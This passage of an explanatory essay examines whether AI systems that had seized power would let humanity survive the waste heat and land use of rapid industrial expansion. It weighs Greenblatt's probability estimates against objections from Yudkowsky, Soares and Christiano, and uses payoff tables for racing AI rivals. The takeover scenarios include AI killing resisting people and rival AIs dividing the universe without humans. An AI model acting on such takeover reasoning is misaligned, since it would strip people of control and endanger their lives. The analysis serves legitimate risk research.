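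Shulman also thinks governments would have to prepare years ahead, for instance by setting up ways to track AI chips and verify agreements. He compares fast growth under fixed election cycles to a British prime minister elected in 1800 still being in office today. If industry doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold in a four-year term. Shulman suggests that even enthusiasts for growth might accept doubling the economy every year instead of every month. Even at that much slower pace, energy use could pass 4 PW in less than eight years.

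He expects some governments to refuse limits, because a country that allowed unrestricted building could become a hundred times richer. His example is the United Arab Emirates, which uses roughly 1 percent of the world's energy. If it doubled its energy use every year while all other countries' use stayed constant, the world would reach 4 PW in about 14 years instead of under eight.

But it could not do this on its own territory. Covering the whole country with Binder's closely packed solar panels would yield only about 3 TW. Nuclear plants releasing 4 PW there would heat each square metre about 35 times as strongly as direct sunlight. The industry would have to spread abroad or out to sea, so a heat treaty that left out the oceans would fail even if every country kept to its limit on land.

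In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman describes military competition as the greatest obstacle to slowing the expansion. A country can restrict nuclear power or genetically modified crops without risking defeat by its neighbours, but one that held back its robot factories might be helpless against them. Shulman thinks a significant slowdown is possible if the great powers can ease that fear. He also thinks a deal is possible, because a country unsure of winning the race would probably dislike being helpless more than it would enjoy dominating the others.

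### One AI in charge

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt considers what would happen after a *takeover*, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. He accepts that systems with no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks even a very weak motive could prevent this, because keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

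An AI that planned to use the resources of other galaxies would lose almost none of them through such a delay. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies move permanently out of reach while the AI waits. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the reachable part of the universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year. A month's delay would therefore put about one part in 60 billion out of reach, which is consistent with Greenblatt's figure of well under a billionth.

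Greenblatt distinguishes between saving people and saving the biosphere. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs would use the fewest resources, which might be a trillionth of what the AI eventually has. He counts this as death unless the person agrees to it or would on reflection. Keeping people physically alive would require more, and preserving Earth more still, though probably less than a billionth. He guesses that moving enough of the growth into space to preserve Earth would take less than three years, and probably less than one.

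That guess assumes industry could start in space very quickly. If a lunar factory had to double every year for 23 years to reach 1 PW, the wait would lose about five billionths of the reachable universe, by Ord's estimate. This is more than Greenblatt allows but still tiny.

An AI with only slight concern for people might put them in cooled shelters and let everything outside die, because this would take fewer resources than preserving their habitat. Greenblatt's argument is therefore better evidence against human extinction than against people losing Earth as a place to live.

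### How Greenblatt gets his numbers

Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might care about people, or it might expect something in return from others who do, such as aliens it met later. He gives a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would fail to keep people alive, so the chance that the AI has a motive and that it is enough is 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70 percent. The AI might also care more than slightly, which lowers the 20 percent to about 15. It might also not want to expand fast.

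He estimates a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. All these figures assume that a takeover has already happened. When he adds deaths from the takeover itself and from any AI that actively wanted to kill people, he expects about half of humanity to die and estimates a 25 percent chance of extinction. Industrial expansion contributes more to that extinction risk than any other single cause.

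The result depends heavily on the 85 percent chance that the AI would care at least a little. One reader of the notes could not justify a figure above 10 to 15 percent. At 12.5 percent, with the same 15 percent chance of failure, the chance that most people die from industrial expansion rises to nearly 90 percent. Nobody has evidence that would settle which figure is closer to the truth, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

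The estimate also assumes that the AI is very patient. Greenblatt says a slight motive would not be enough if a month's delay reduced the value an AI placed on results by much more than one part in a million. A discount of just 0.0012 percent a year reaches that level. At 5 percent a year, a normal discount rate for a human investor, a month's delay reduces the value by 0.4 percent, thousands of times his threshold. He argues, however, that very impatient systems would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with people.

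A slight motive could also fail through neglect. Greenblatt points out that human organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when these need few resources. An AI might similarly prefer that people survived but never get round to protecting them. He thinks this is unlikely but possible.

A commenter on Redwood Research's notes objects that slight concern need not grow with wealth. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might value Earth as highly as a million stars and still give it up for a galaxy of 100 billion. Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, which leads an AI to spend a small fraction of whatever it has. He notes that few people would kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy, and he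 thinks this kind of concern is fairly natural, though not guaranteed.

Yudkowsky makes a similar objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI that had enclosed the Sun would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's energy by leaving Earth its sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he would not give that to someone just because they asked. Arnault could receive millions of such requests, though, while an AI would have only one Earth to spare. His refusal still shows that needing to give up very little is not enough reason by itself to spare Earth, which Greenblatt accepts.

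### Would an AI care even slightly?

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI is unlikely to have even slight concern for humans. He calls producing such concern "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He and Yudkowsky write in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of their book's online supplement, that an AI's liking for people would probably become distorted by its other preferences. They compare such an AI to conservationists who want to protect nature, many of whom would remove its most painful parasites if they had the power. An AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly want to change them.

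Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways an AI could care about people and still give them a terrible future. It might grant everyone's wishes without safeguards, until someone wished for humanity to die. It might give people a small habitable world but hold them forever to the values of the 2020s. It might count nearly every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber all other animals.

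Christiano, replying in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that killing people would add between a billionth and a trillionth to an AI's resources, so even a very weak preference for or against their survival would decide whether it killed them. A trillionth of what humanity now earns is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods they doubt exist. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would lack such preferences, since preferences seem to form in messy ways.

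The two continued the argument in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a 2023 post by Soares. Soares worried that an AI could satisfy people's wishes one at a time and lead them to an outcome they would never have chosen at the start. Christiano thought this set the standard too high. He argued that anyone trying to help a weaker species would notice if it objected to being killed and would try something else, so an AI could avoid murdering people without a complete theory of what they would ultimately want.

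Christiano has the better argument on heat. Many of the bad futures that Yudkowsky and Soares list still include living people, who would need tolerable temperatures. An AI could get human values badly wrong and still know that people die in saturated air at 40 °C. Soares also concedes that an AI may well care a little about "something kinda like humans". He doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces people with an improved copy, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. The argument about heat leaves open whether the AI would care about actual people at all.

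### Would people fight back?

Some critics of Greenblatt's estimate think he leaves out human resistance. They expect people to fight as fields disappear and seas heat up, which would give the AI a reason to kill them unrelated to land or heat. On this view, a takeover would usually end with nearly everyone alive or nearly everyone dead, because an AI would rarely kill billions by accident and then leave the angry survivors alone.

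A commenter on Redwood Research's notes says people might respond to an AI only slightly more capable than humanity as a whole by launching missiles, sabotaging its machines, or building a rival AI. Greenblatt replies that human coups usually kill few people, and that an AI could gain power gradually without provoking a war. Other readers object that an AI, unlike a coup leader, might have no use for subjects to rule over.

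Resistance would be a serious threat only while the AI was still weak. Once it had petawatts of power, it would have enough to guard people instead of killing them. Shulman notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. If AI guards were equally efficient, ten guards for each of 8 billion people would need only 1.6 TW for their thinking, or 0.04 percent of 4 PW.

It would therefore matter when people noticed the damage. If industry doubled every year, they would get little warning from rising temperatures, but they would see the loss of farmland sooner. If the AI killed people for resisting, the cause of death would be their interference, even though habitat degradation or hunger had started the conflict.

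### When rivals race

Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. One competitor can lose a large share of what there is to win by delaying a few days, even though the same delay makes almost no difference to an entire civilisation. This is also true of rival companies and countries.

Suppose A and B each control half of the world's industry. A pauses to build shelters or move its factories into space, while B keeps growing. Afterwards both grow at the same rate, so A never catches up. If the pause lasts t and industry doubles every d, A's share becomes:

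1/(1 + 2^(t/d))

| Length of A's pause | A's share if industry doubles yearly | A's share if industry doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 49% | 33% |
| 3 months | 46% | 11% |
| 1 year | 33% | 0.02% |

If industry doubles every year, a month's pause lowers A's share of all industry by about 1.4 percentage points. That is nearly a billion times the one part in 60 billion that a single AI with no rivals would lose from the same delay.

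Giving up growth would also let A do little for the climate. If A and B each start at 10 TW and double every year, their total reaches the 4 PW limit after 7.6 years. If A stays at 10 TW, the total reaches the limit after 8.6 years, with almost all of it coming from B. With ten equal competitors, one of them stopping delays reaching the limit by about eight weeks.

Both sides might race even if they care about people. Suppose each side values all of the world's industry at 100 points and a liveable Earth at 20 points, and Earth stays liveable only if both slow down.

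| | B slows down | B keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 70, B gets 70 | A gets almost 0, B gets almost 100 |
| **A keeps growing** | A gets almost 100, B gets almost 0 | A gets 50, B gets 50 |

A and B each get more by growing, whatever the other does, so both grow. They end up with 50 points each, when they could have had 70 each if both had held back. Both care somewhat about people, but better values would help only if each side valued a liveable Earth more than the share of industry it stood to lose.

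An agreement can change this if each side finds out quickly when the other cheats. Suppose A and B agree to slow down, and A will start growing again as soon as it catches B growing in secret. Earth then becomes unliveable, but B keeps whatever lead it gained before A noticed. Cheating is worthwhile for B only if its share rises above 70 percent, which requires a lead of 1.2 doublings. A therefore has almost 15 months to discover the cheating at yearly doublings, or just over five weeks at monthly doublings.

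If each side values a liveable Earth at only 1 point, B now needs a lead of only 0.06 of a doubling. Inspectors would have to catch B within three weeks if each doubling takes a year, or within two days if it takes a month. Slight concern for people can therefore sustain an agreement only if inspection is almost continuous. A rule that cheaters must dismantle what they have built would give inspectors more time, as long as the other parties could enforce it.

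The agreement would also have to cover newcomers, since anyone left out could keep doubling their industry. Both sides would keep their shares, and the total they divided would shrink by perhaps a few billionths, so they would have strong reason to sign if they trusted the inspections.

AI systems might reach such an agreement more easily than governments, for example if they could inspect one another's programs. That would help people only if at least one of the systems wanted Earth to stay liveable. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that several AI systems could divide up the universe peacefully and "forget to include humanity in negotiations". In the example, neither side gains from agreeing to slow down if neither values a liveable Earth.

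### An AI's own need for a cool planet

An AI might also limit the heat because machines work better in cool surroundings. But this motive is weak at the temperatures that harm people, since even 12 K of warming would reduce industrial output by less than a tenth.

If a 4 PW industry warms Earth by 6 K and loses 5 percent of its output to cooling as a result, it has 3.8 PW of useful power. Doubling the industry to 8 PW would raise the warming to about 12 K and the loss to 10 percent, but useful power would still grow by 89 percent, to 7.2 PW. An AI that cared only about output would accept the extra warming. If ten equal competitors shared the planet, each would have even less reason to limit its growth, because nine-tenths of the cooling losses it caused would fall on the others.

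An AI would have a much stronger self-interested reason to limit waste heat near the threshold for a runaway greenhouse, which could begin at 10 to 20 PW and would eventually destroy everything the AI had built on the surface. A careful AI might stay at 5 PW, half the lower figure. Earth would still warm by nearly 8 K, which would be dangerous for people in most inhabited places.

Even that restraint depends on the AI wanting to keep its industry on Earth for a long time. An AI that planned to move its industry into space within a decade could use Earth as a construction site and leave before its own machines failed.

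As long as machines needed human repair crews, their owners would have a practical reason to keep those workers alive, but not other people. That reason would disappear once robots took over the repairs. If the owners wanted cool air for their computers, they would still have no need to keep that air breathable or leave any land for crops.
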